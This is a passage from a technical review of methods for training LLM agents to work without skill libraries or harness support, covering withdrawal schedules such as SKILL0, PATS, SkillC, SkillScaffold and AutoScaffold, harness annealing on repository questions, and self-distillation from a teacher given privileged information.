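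Testing helpfulness every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered the final score from 87.9% to 78.1%, while testing every 5 steps made almost no difference. These scores are reported without the spread between runs. When Shi and colleagues repeated SKILL0 on ALFWorld with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 3 to 5 points. The losses of 12 to 14 points are therefore probably real, but the gain of 1.6 points could be noise.

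### Revising guidance instead of only removing it

Shi and colleagues object that one-way removal assumes the model will always need less text next. As a model improves, its mistakes change, and it may need different guidance before it needs none. Their method, PATS, starts with an empty library and lets it grow, change and shrink. For each type of task it keeps a running average of the success rate, in which the latest batch counts for a tenth. On ALFWorld, the average selects one of four actions:

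| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Library at its limit of 30 entries or 2,000 tokens | Prune: delete or shorten entries |
| Success rate of 85% or more | Compress: merge or delete entries |
| Success rate from 30% to 85% | Revise: rewrite existing entries |
| Success rate below 30% | Expand: add concrete advice |

A separate 7B model proposes the edits after reading summaries of successful and failed attempts at the same task. Software checks each edit, which takes effect only in the next batch. At step 1 of one run, all eight attempts at a heating task failed, and the library gained a rule to heat the object before placing it. By step 48 the model was succeeding at heating tasks often enough for the software to switch to revising entries, and by step 125 the software was compressing them. Across the runs with the 1.5B model, the library grew to 29 entries by step 25, then shrank to seven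 by the end.

PATS then removes any remaining written guidance. On ALFWorld, this raised the 1.5B model's score by 1.7 points and lowered the 7B model's by 0.7, so neither model depended much on that guidance.

The best evidence for revision is that PATS did no better with a library whose entries could not be revised than with no library. On ALFWorld, the 1.5B model scored 80.7% with the full method, 68.1% when the software could add and delete entries but not revise them, and 73.6% with no library. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a request, the 7B model scored 78.4%, 73.1% and 73.7%, in the same order.

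It is less clear that PATS's lead over SKILL0 comes from revision. Three papers report SKILL0 alongside plain GRPO on ALFWorld, all tested without skills:

| Source and model size | GRPO | SKILL0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 3B | 79.9 | 87.9 | +8.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, 7B | 81.8 | 89.8 | +8.0 |
| Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, 7B | 77.6 | 85.9 | +8.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, 7B | 71.67 | 78.10 | +6.43 |
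| Shi and colleagues, 1.5B | 67.86 | 57.62 | −10.24 |

The scores vary too much to compare across papers, but SKILL0's lead over GRPO is steadier, at 6 to 8 points for the 3B and 7B models. One-way removal therefore works at those sizes, but it failed in the only test with a smaller model.

Unlike SKILL0, PATS uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to read and apply skills. Without this warm-up, PATS's score with the 1.5B model falls from 80.7% to 47.9%, below SKILL0's 57.6%. SKILL0's failure at that size may therefore be due more to a small model's inability to use skills than to how SKILL0 removes them.

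SKILL0's results on question answering with a search engine are weaker than its average gain suggests. With a 3B model, SKILL0 scores an average of 6.6 points higher than the same training without skills, but most of that gain comes from one of the seven test sets. On that set, Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the score rose from 24.0 to 63.7. When Shi and colleagues reran SKILL0 with a 7B model, it scored 37.6 on Bamboogle, compared with 66.9 in the original paper.

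### Giving more credit for success without the skill

SKILL0 and PATS change the prompt but not the learning rule. Lin and colleagues argue that this misses the difference between successes that needed the skill and successes that would have happened anyway, because every attempt in an ordinary GRPO group has the same prompt. Their method, SkillC, has the model attempt the same task both with and without the skill, and gives extra credit for success without it.

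The advantage of an attempt has two parts. One compares its reward $R$ with the whole batch, as usual. The other, which counts for 0.4 as much, compares it only with attempts made under the same condition and then adds or subtracts a correction $C$:

$$A_{\text{cond}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R - \mu^+}{\sigma^+} - C & \text{with the skill} \\[2mm] \dfrac{R - \mu^-}{\sigma^-} + C & \text{without it} \end{cases}$$

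Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards under each condition. $C$ grows with the gap between the two success rates and is zero when the skill does not help.

Suppose three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four succeeds without it. If these eight attempts are the whole batch and $C$ equals the gap between the two success rates, 0.5, ordinary normalisation gives every success an advantage of +1. SkillC gives about +1.03 to a success with the skill and about +1.89 to a success without it. As the gap closes, $C$ shrinks to zero and the extra credit for succeeding without the skill disappears.

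On ALFWorld, SkillC averaged 90.6% without skills over five runs, compared with 85.9% for SKILL0. The score fell to 87.3% when Lin and colleagues stopped mixing attempts with and without skills within an update, and to 88.4% when they kept the mixture but compared all attempts against one shared average. Contrasting the two conditions seems to help, but only by a few points.

The gains came on the harder tasks. The success rate on Pick2 rose from 55.5% to 88.9%, while the rate on Pick, which SKILL0 had solved completely, fell to 88.5%. Lin and colleagues' explanation for the drop is that when the model nearly always succeeds, the difference between the two conditions is mostly noise and can lead the software to remove a skill too early.

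SkillC also criticises SKILL0 for withdrawing skills on a preset timetable, and describes its own schedule as wholly driven by data. SkillC does drop a type of task from the skill set when its measured gap falls below zero. But on ALFWorld it also caps the number of active types at 6, then 3, then 0, which is SKILL0's timetable. In the same results table, GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that also gives credit to individual steps, scores 90.8% without any skills. A better learning rule may therefore do as much for the final score as carefully withdrawing skills.

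### Giving guidance only where the model fails

A schedule can also work task by task. In *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model first makes four attempts at a task without skills, then writes four candidate skills based on those attempts. The software scores each skill without running the task again, by measuring how much the skill raises the probability the model gives to its successful attempts and lowers the probability it gives to its failed ones. If the best skill's score is positive, that skill goes into the prompt for four more attempts. Otherwise, the model makes those attempts without a skill.

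The guidance fades as the model improves, so withdrawing it requires no timetable. On ALFWorld, the software supplied a skill almost every time all four unaided attempts had failed, and rarely when all four had succeeded. Success rose by 21.1 points where all four had failed and fell by 2.3 where all four had succeeded. Removing the rule that a skill needs a positive score cut the final result from 94.8% to 85.8%.

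Zhong and colleagues chose this scoring method because direct tests of a skill are noisy. They estimated the effect of a single skill on a single task twice, with eight attempts per condition each time, and the two estimates had opposite signs in 16% of the cases where neither was zero. SKILL0's helpfulness test is less affected by this noise because it averages over many tasks of the same type.

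They also tested internalisation more directly than a single final score does. Early in training, they picked out training tasks on which skills had helped the model succeed, and they later tested the model on the same tasks without skills.

| Benchmark | Rise in success without skills (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 19.7 | 0.0 to 39.5 |
| ALFWorld | 29.6 | 20.4 to 38.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 65.0 | 56.0 to 73.5 |
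| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 16.6 | 10.7 to 22.5 |

The tasks are the same at both times, so an easier test set cannot explain the rise. Ordinary practice could explain some of it, since the model kept training on the same distribution of tasks and would probably have improved without skills too. There is no comparison with a second model that trained for the same number of steps without skills and was tested on the same tasks. An ablation partly fills this gap. When the model wrote skills but never used them in its attempts, it scored 90.3% on ALFWorld, against 94.8% for the full method.

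### Guidance that is too strong

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a hint can be too strong. It can make every attempt succeed, which leaves GRPO no difference between attempts to learn from. It can also let the model succeed by relying on the hint, so the model never learns to solve the task alone.

The method uses GPT-5.5 as a teacher for a much smaller model. Every ten steps, the teacher reads the training records, looks for recurring mistakes and writes advice for each type of task. The software tests new advice on tasks kept out of training, and the teacher compares the scores with those for the old advice and for no advice. The teacher also decides how often the advice appears, up to a limit of half the groups, so the smaller model always gets some practice without it. The teacher's instructions suggest reducing support once the smaller model succeeds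 more than half the time without help.

With this method, a 1.5B model reached 93.9% on ALFWorld without guidance, against 86.7% for GiGPO alone. Showing the advice in every group lowered the result to 86.0%, and skipping the tests of new advice lowered it to 79.8%. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues held the skill library published with SKILL0 fixed throughout training, the model scored 78.6%, well below GiGPO alone. This agrees with SKILL0's own result for a constant budget, but it does not test SKILL0's withdrawal of skills.

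PATS casts some doubt on the idea that a model needs regular practice without help. It kept its library in the prompt for every training attempt, and its models still did well on ALFWorld without it. The library had changed and shrunk before it was removed, which may matter more than whether some attempts had no guidance.

AutoScaffold gives the clearest evidence that support should sometimes increase again. In one ALFWorld run, the teacher had cut its advice almost to zero by step 80, then increased it for Pick2, which was still difficult. To test these revisions, Zhang, Hu and colleagues copied the model at several points between steps 20 and 80 and trained each copy for 20 more steps with the new advice, the old advice or none. The new advice gave the best result at every point. Because the copies compared at each point started from the same weights, this experiment isolates the effect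 of revision better than a comparison between whole methods. It does not show that a weaker teacher could write equally useful advice.

The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where the hints were the opening parts of worked solutions. The teacher raised the average share of the solution it revealed from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps, then reduced it to 26.7% by the end. QuestA, an earlier method with a fixed schedule, revealed 50% for 100 steps and 25% after that. AutoScaffold scored 62.4% after 350 steps, and QuestA scored 61.1% after 1,100.

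### Guidance in the environment

Guidance can also reach the model through the environment's replies instead of the prompt. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) calls such an environment feedback-enriched. Early replies suggest actions, while later ones only add detail about the situation. This shift happens both within an attempt and over training. For example, if an agent tried to heat a cup in a closed microwave, an early reply might suggest opening the door, while a later one might only mention that the door is closed, leaving the model to decide what to do.

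The paper reports that its method outperformed training in the ordinary environment on SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. The gains held for several sizes of Qwen3 model and three learning algorithms. The paper also reports that the guidance ended up in the weights, and that training was stable only when all the attempts in a group received consistent feedback.

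That last condition conflicts with some of the other methods. In GRPO, an attempt can look better than others in its group because it had more help. AutoScaffold avoids this by giving every attempt in a group the same prompt. SkillScaffold puts aided and unaided attempts in one group, so that a task that always fails without help yields some successes to learn from. SkillC also mixes them, but corrects for the difference. No study has compared all three arrangements with the same model and tasks. In SkillC's ablation, using a shared average lowered performance by 2.2 points, which suggests that the damage from mixing without a correction can be modest.

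### Where agents that keep their skills do better

Withdrawal lowers performance in some comparisons. The table compares agents that keep using their skills with the skill-free agent in the same study. SkillRL, Skill1 and Evolving-RL all train with skills and normally keep them afterwards.

| Study and benchmark | Keeps its skills | Works without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, ALFWorld | SkillRL, 91.4 | PATS, 89.3 |
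| Shi and colleagues, search questions | SkillRL, 46.0 | PATS, 45.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, WebShop | SkillRL, 72.1 | PATS, 78.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, ALFWorld | Skill1, 97.5 | SkillC, 90.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, WebShop | Skill1, 82.9 | SkillC, 74.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues, ALFWorld | Skill1, 91.8 | SkillScaffold, 94.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues, WebShop | Evolving-RL, 41.8 | SkillScaffold, 45.1 |

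The SkillC comparison shows the largest advantage for keeping skills. In that comparison, RetroAgent, another agent that keeps its skills, also scored 94.9% on ALFWorld. PATS trails SkillRL by only 2.1 points on ALFWorld and 0.8 on search questions, though the search result comes from a single seed. SkillRL also uses longer prompts, with about 30,000 tokens per task on ALFWorld compared with 10,500 for PATS.

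These rows compare different training methods. The dependence gap instead measures how much a single agent depends on its skills, and it varies widely. When Shi and colleagues removed SkillRL's skills on ALFWorld, the 7B model's score fell by 6.7 points and the 1.5B model's by 24.5. When Zhong and colleagues removed Evolving-RL's skills, its score fell from 41.8% to 27.7% on WebShop but rose from 74.8% to 77.0% on ALFWorld. Although SkillRL uses skills constantly, its 7B model still scored 84.8% without them, compared with 71.7% for GRPO. SkillRL also had a supervised warm-up, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of constant guidance.

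### Choosing a withdrawal schedule

The methods differ in what triggers withdrawal, whether support can return, and what they add to the cost of training.

| Method | What triggers withdrawal | Can support return? | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0 | A shrinking budget; tests choose the files | The budget never rises | Regular tests; about 14% more time per step than GRPO |
| PATS | High success on a type of task, then removal of the rest at the end | Yes | A warm-up and a second model to edit the library |
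| SkillC | No measured benefit, under a shrinking cap | No | Paired attempts; about 26% more time per step early on |
| SkillScaffold | No candidate skill with a positive score for the task | Yes | Writing and scoring candidate skills |
| AutoScaffold | The teacher's decision | Yes | A strong teacher model, at a few dollars per run |

For a team that already has a skill library and a model of at least 3 billion parameters, SKILL0's three stages are a reasonable starting point because the method is simple and three separate papers report that it outperforms GRPO. A smaller model probably needs a warm-up first. If some types of task still fail after their skills are removed, a schedule that can restore or rewrite guidance is a better choice than removing the skills more slowly, which did badly in the only test of it.

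With any schedule, the team should also train a second copy of the model with the same reward and number of steps but no guidance. Several of the unsuccessful versions above ended below that baseline, which was hard to tell from their scores with skills in the prompt. The model's success rate without skills, measured separately for each type of task, is also a better basis than the step count for deciding when to withdraw guidance. Once the model solves a type of task about half the time without guidance, the team can begin withdrawing the guidance for that type.

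## Training the model to make the harness's decisions

Withdrawing harness control requires the model to make decisions that software used to make, such as whether a draft answer is good enough, and the model may have had no practice making them. This differs from withdrawing a skill, which only removes text from the prompt.

Suppose the repository agent's draft says where the program sets its timeout but not what happens when the timeout expires, and the agent searches again only because the checker rejects the draft. Fine-tuning on this run teaches the model to search after a rejection, but not to notice that a draft is incomplete. Without the checker, the incomplete draft would probably be the final answer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that in several, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, a reply with no tool call ends the run.

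### Obeying a checker and judging for oneself

Models are much better at correcting an error when it seems to come from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

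The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Tsui traces this to training data, since the typical example in common fine-tuning datasets contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76%.

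That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to work without a checker, but it comes from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Even a correct judgement may not change what an agent does. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that had silently failed and returned paragraphs about other subjects. The agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them, but when the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

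A stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. Training on search tasks did not solve the problem either. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. A model that replaces a checker therefore has to recognise when a draft is weak and act on that.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) proposes labelling each important step in a run by what started it: the model alone, the model after a harness message, or the harness itself. In the timeout example, the second search would be labelled as started by the model after a harness message. Before training, a team could use these labels to count how many of the good decisions in its recorded runs the model made.

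### How Harness Annealing Training works

Yang and colleagues designed Harness Annealing Training to teach the model to write the harness's decisions itself. It uses supervised fine-tuning throughout, with no reward. Its four harnesses come from the support ladder, which starts with tools ($H_1$) and adds state ($H_2$), then workflow ($H_3$), then verification ($H_4$).

GPT-5.5 served as the teacher. It attempted 464 questions about code repositories three times in each harness, and 5,007 runs remained after filtering. Software then cut each run into records, one for each decision. For the timeout question, a record might look like this:

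| Part of the record | Example | Does the model learn to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The question, the files read so far, and any harness messages that remain | No |
| Judgement | The draft does not explain what happens on expiry, so more evidence is needed | Yes |
| Action | Search for the code that catches the timeout error | Yes |

The loss covers only the judgement and the action:

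$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\text{judgement}_t, \text{action}_t \mid \text{observation}_t).$$

Yang and colleagues call this layered supervision. It trains the model to write out the harness's decisions before it acts, which ordinary fine-tuning on whole runs does not do. Fixed rules generate the judgements from the recorded run, without calls to another model, so the quality of the judgements depends on those rules. The checker in $H_4$ is also simple. It can reject drafts that are short, hedged or unsupported, and it allows at most two keyword searches to repair them.

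Training starts with layered records from the full harness. Three annealing stages then add runs from $H_3$, $H_2$ and $H_1$, in that order. Each stage also replays records from fuller harnesses so that the model does not forget what it learned from them. In the first two stages, cue dropout removes part of the harness's text from some of the new records but keeps the target judgement and action the same, which trains the model to make the same decision with less help.

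| Model and stage | New runs as recorded | New runs with cues removed | Replay from fuller harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, $H_3$ | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 9B, $H_2$ | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 9B, $H_1$ | 50% | – | 50% |
| 35B, $H_3$ | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 35B, $H_2$ | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 35B, $H_1$ | 50% | – | 50% |

The stages are short. For the 9B model, they took 111, 129 and 144 updates and trained only a small set of added weights. All the runs used for training came from the teacher, so the model got no training in recovering from its own mistakes.

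### Results in all four harnesses

Yang and colleagues tested the model after every stage in every harness. "Annealed to $H_2$" means that training had gone through the $H_3$ and $H_2$ stages. The scores for the 9B model are:

| Benchmark | 9B model | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | $H_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-QA | Untrained | 59.93 | 62.92 | 67.28 | 66.79 |
| SWE-QA | Layered, $H_4$ runs only | 71.99 | 75.94 | 77.47 | 75.70 |
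| SWE-QA | Annealed to $H_3$ | 77.41 | 77.15 | 75.10 | 75.66 |
| SWE-QA | Annealed to $H_2$ | 77.00 | 76.62 | 76.43 | 76.45 |
| SWE-QA | Annealed to $H_1$ | 76.30 | 75.12 | 74.43 | 74.16 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Untrained | 57.96 | 63.19 | 66.40 | 66.39 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Layered, $H_4$ runs only | 74.64 | 77.81 | 76.87 | 78.25 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Annealed to $H_3$ | 77.06 | 77.96 | 75.97 | 77.54 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Annealed to $H_2$ | 77.73 | 77.83 | 76.98 | 78.30 |
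| SWE-QA-Pro | Annealed to $H_1$ | 77.12 | 77.40 | 77.94 | 77.47 |

With tools alone ($H_1$), layered supervision raised the SWE-QA score from 59.93 to 71.99, and annealing to $H_2$ raised it to 77.00. That is slightly above the model's 75.70 in the full harness ($H_4$) before annealing. Annealing also reduced the dependence gap, which is the $H_4$ score minus the $H_1$ score, from 3.71 points to −0.55, so the model then scored slightly higher with tools alone than in the full harness. The range of scores across all four harnesses fell from 5.48 points to 0.57. SWE-QA-Pro shows the same pattern, with a smaller gain from annealing of 3.09 points.

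More than two-thirds of the total gain with tools alone therefore came from layered supervision, before annealing began. The timing of the rest is also odd, because the SWE-QA score with tools alone peaked at 77.41 after the $H_3$ stage, which was meant to teach workflow. The later stage, meant to teach the model to track its own state, did not raise that score further.

The matrix provides little evidence about verification because the checker had not helped the untrained 9B model, so there was no benefit to keep when it was removed. The checker may have been too simple to help. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work across seven frontier coding models. Instructions and reminders to check brought modest gains that depended on the model, while the results supported independent review more strongly.

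The 35B model had less to gain:

| Benchmark | 35B model | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | $H_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-QA | Untrained | 78.14 | 75.66 | 75.72 | 76.23 |
| SWE-QA | Layered, $H_4$ runs only | 80.60 | 79.85 | 80.13 | 81.15 |
| SWE-QA | Annealed to $H_3$ | 80.33 | 81.71 | 79.61 | 79.71 |
| SWE-QA | Annealed to $H_2$ | 81.00 | 81.48 | 80.04 | 80.42 |
| SWE-QA | Annealed to $H_1$ | 80.51 | 81.23 | 79.62 | 81.03 |
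| SWE-QA-Pro | Untrained | 72.16 | 73.58 | 74.30 | 73.53 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Layered, $H_4$ runs only | 81.82 | 82.72 | 82.48 | 83.95 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Annealed to $H_3$ | 79.88 | 82.96 | 81.61 | 82.03 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Annealed to $H_2$ | 83.18 | 81.65 | 81.52 | 81.85 |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Annealed to $H_1$ | 81.06 | 82.42 | 82.20 | 81.77 |

Annealing to $H_2$ raised the model's tools-only scores on the two benchmarks by 0.40 and 1.36 points. Averaged over both benchmarks and all four harnesses, however, the version without annealing scored slightly higher, at 81.59 against 81.39. The trained model's good tools-only score on SWE-QA is weak evidence of internalisation, because the untrained model already did best there without the harness. Layered supervision raised the tools-only score on SWE-QA-Pro by almost 10 points, but scores rose by a similar amount in every harness, which looks more like a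 general improvement in answers than internalisation.

The last stage trains on tools-only runs, but it lowered the tools-only score in all four cases, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. A team using this method would therefore need to test after each stage and keep the best version.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning collapsed

Yang and colleagues compared layered supervision with direct supervision, their term for ordinary fine-tuning on whole runs. The table gives the 9B model's SWE-QA scores in the two most minimal harnesses. Each row shows a separate model trained on runs from only one harness.

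| Source of the training runs | Ordinary, tested in $H_1$ | Ordinary, tested in $H_2$ | Layered, tested in $H_1$ | Layered, tested in $H_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ | 32.45 | 65.83 | 72.48 | 75.18 |
| $H_2$ | 16.76 | 57.83 | 53.73 | 69.23 |
| $H_3$ | 17.91 | 64.15 | 62.27 | 67.52 |
| $H_4$ | 16.51 | 60.21 | 71.99 | 75.94 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on full-harness runs, the model's score with tools alone fell from 59.93 to 16.51, on a scale whose minimum is 5. The 35B model's score fell similarly, from 78.14 to 24.58.

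Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have damaged some ability that the state layer then made up for. In the first row of the table, a model trained only on tools-only runs scored 32.45 in the tools-only harness and twice that when the software added state tracking. The model cannot have learned to rely on state tracking from runs that had none, which suggests that dependence on the harness is not the full explanation.

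One candidate is the ability to finish. The state layer detects repeated steps, and without it a model that keeps repeating steps may never give an answer. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of failure in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*. They automatically tuned a harness to suit a 30B model, then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's runs. In that harness, the fine-tuning lowered average success on seven office and coding tasks from 78.0% to 63.1%. In one payroll task, the fine-tuned model had the right result but viewed the same output 29 times and never submitted it, while the original model had finished in 14 to 20 steps. Counting how many of the collapsed runs on SWE-QA ended without an answer would show whether the same thing happened there.

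Imitation does not always do this. The same procedure raised success from 29.2% to 35.5% in the harness that Yu and colleagues had not tuned. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8B model on 1,000 tools-only runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised its score on their benchmark from 30.03 to 34.34 out of 50. Yang and colleagues used a different base model, teacher and tools, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they show that ordinary fine-tuning can work on this task and that the version that scored 16.51 is a weak baseline.

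Changing the harness also changes how the input looks, which can hurt a trained model even when the correct decisions stay the same. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a 2B model on simple web tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in its observations. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the contents, available actions and rewards did not change. Showing the menu of actions as a list left the success rate at 86.0%.

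Some of the loss after a harness is removed could therefore occur because the input is unfamiliar to the model. Unfamiliar input could also explain part of annealing's benefit, because records with fewer harness messages look more like those from the bare harness. An evaluator can test for this by rearranging the harness's text without removing any of it. If the score drops sharply, the model is sensitive to layout, and a drop after removal does not by itself show that the model needed the harness's decisions.

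### Whether the model learned when to stop

Task scores do not show which decisions a model has learned to make. Yang and colleagues therefore tested one decision directly: whether to call another tool or give the final answer. They took 395 points from recorded runs on 128 questions and removed the harness's messages layer by layer from the text shown to the model. At 319 of these points the recorded run had continued, and at 76 it had stopped. The measure is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for stopping and one for continuing:

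$$F_{\text{macro}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{1,\text{stop}} + F_{1,\text{continue}}\right), \qquad F_{1,c} = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}.$$

$TP_c$ counts correct predictions of choice $c$, $FP_c$ counts wrong predictions of $c$, and $FN_c$ counts the cases of $c$ that the model missed. A model that always chose to continue would score about 45 out of 100.

| 9B model | $H_1$ messages | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | $H_4$ |
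|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, $H_4$ runs only | 64.43 | 94.31 | 95.75 | 95.71 |
| Annealed to $H_3$ | 78.12 | 93.25 | 94.66 | 94.66 |
| Annealed to $H_2$ | 83.95 | 92.57 | 94.31 | 94.31 |
| Annealed to $H_1$ | 87.79 | 92.23 | 93.60 | 93.95 |

With only the tools-level text, the score rose from 64.43 to 87.79 over the three stages, and accuracy on the 160 late decisions rose from 62.5% to 83.1%. Before annealing, the model would have continued at 58 of the 76 points where the recorded run stopped, and stopped too early at two. After annealing, it would have continued at 23 of the 76 and stopped too early at four. The original problem was therefore almost entirely a failure to stop. Even before annealing, the model chose the right tool about 96% of the time.

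The table is limited evidence about harness control in general, for two reasons. First, before annealing, removing the verification and workflow messages barely changes the score, while removing the state messages lowers it by 30 points, so the improvement is in stopping without state messages. Second, the score with full messages fell slightly after annealing, from 95.71 to 93.95, which accounts for part of the narrowing of the gap.

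The probe also cannot show whether the model recognises a weak draft. Yang and colleagues kept only runs in which the checker had rejected nothing. The model also read the recorded reasoning before choosing its action, so it only had to act on good reasoning, not produce it. A more direct test would take drafts that the checker rejected, delete the rejection, and check whether the model still looked for the missing evidence.

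The last stage improved stopping, raising the probe score from 83.95 to 87.79, but the task score with tools alone fell on both benchmarks. A model can also learn to stop at about the right time by counting steps instead of judging its results. To detect this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compare runs at the same step. They take how often an agent answers when every result so far was useless, and subtract how often it answers when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. An agent that stops based only on the step count scores zero, and one that stops because its source keeps failing scores above zero. For the four open models, the difference ranged from −0.11 to −0.02 when the harness did not force an answer, and was at least +0.33 when it forced one after five useless results.

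State support may be the hardest part of a harness for a model to internalise. Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, trained a 1.7B model with a harness and then hid one kind of harness message at a time on new ALFWorld tasks. Hiding warnings about loops and failed actions lowered success from 63.4% to 56.0%, while hiding state tracking lowered it to 37.3%. The comparison is uneven, because the state messages appeared at every step and included the list of available actions. A model can learn to notice that it is repeating itself, but training can't put the current list of actions into its weights, so it must still get that information at run time.

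### Transfer to banking

Yang and colleagues also tested the 9B model on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking section of τ³-Bench, where an agent must find and apply a bank's rules. Training had used only questions about code. The model did best at an intermediate stage of annealing, as it had on SWE-QA, and beat ordinary fine-tuning by a modest margin.

Every version of the model ran in the same banking harness, so the test measures whether the training carried over to a new subject. It doesn't show whether the model would need less support there. Each of the 97 tasks is worth about one percentage point, so a lead of a few points could be chance.

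### How much of the gain comes from annealing

Yang and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. This is a concern because, in the layered results, models trained on runs from $H_1$ to $H_4$ scored 72.48, 53.73, 62.27 and 71.99 with tools alone, and the amount of support does not explain that order. The $H_2$ model did worse than a model with no training. These differences may come partly from the data and partly from chance, and most of them are larger than the 5-point gain from annealing.

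The annealed models also had more training than the model they started from, and on a different mix of data. A fair comparison would continue training the starting model for the same number of updates on a shuffled mix of all four sources. If that did as well, the order of the stages would not matter. Layered training on tools-only runs, with no annealing, gave 77.52 on SWE-QA-Pro, almost the same as the 77.73 after annealing to $H_2$. On SWE-QA, it gave 72.48, compared with 77.00 after annealing. The evidence that a model needs to learn from harness-supported runs at all therefore comes mainly from SWE-QA.

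The comparison between layered and ordinary supervision has a similar problem. The two recipes differ in whether the model learns to write the judgements, but also in how they divide the runs, how many tokens they train on and how many updates they make. The comparison therefore can't show how much of layered supervision's large advantage comes from learning to write the judgements.

The judge is given only the final answers, not the runs behind them, so its scores don't show whether the agent found the evidence or guessed correctly. In one case from the Sphinx documentation software, the model before annealing repeated an unproductive search, while the annealed model changed its approach and answered after 20 tool calls. But that answer relied on a function of the same name in another file, and the agent had not checked that it was the right one. GPT-5.5 was both teacher and judge, so the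 trained models may have scored higher partly because they write like it.

For a team with a model of about 9 billion parameters, layered training on tools-only runs is the sensible first experiment, because it needs no harness beyond the tools and did nearly as well on one benchmark. Annealing is worth trying if a large dependence gap remains. A team whose model already does as well with tools alone as with the full harness can remove everything but the tools.

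Some decisions may not be worth training into the model. The rule that forced an answer after five useless results raised success when the search tool failed for every model tested, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average across all test conditions from 50.1% to 59.8%. For most of the open models, software could read the judgement of whether a result was useless from the model's reasoning, without an extra call and with almost no loss. The limit of five needs tuning, because it can force an answer just before a slow source recovers.

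## Distilling from a teacher that sees extra information

The methods so far give the model guidance or harness messages during training and then remove them. Another approach has nothing to remove, because the model being trained never receives them. It uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the task together with a worked solution, a hint, a skill or an error message. The student receives only the task, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The teacher's extra text is called privileged information because it is available in training but not at deployment.

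One origin of this kind of distillation is learning with privileged information, which Vapnik and Vashist proposed in 2009. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in their critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that the extra information originally only helped to identify difficult training examples and was never used in the final decision. The other origin is context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. *Skill-SD* (2026) applies context distillation to agents. Its teacher reads short skills drawn from past attempts instead of a reference solution, because a task with many steps usually has more than one right solution.

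### How on-policy self-distillation works

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an attempt $y$ at a task $x$. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the task, the privileged information $c$ and the attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

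$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<n}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}.$$

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and is the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Training changes only the student's weights.

Suppose the repository agent has found the timeout setting and written "Next I will". The teacher also sees a skill that tells it to find the code that uses a setting before answering. If only three continuations are possible, the probabilities might be:

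| Next token | Student | Teacher | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 0.70 | 0.10 | Less likely |
| search | 0.20 | 0.70 | More likely |
| open | 0.10 | 0.20 | More likely |

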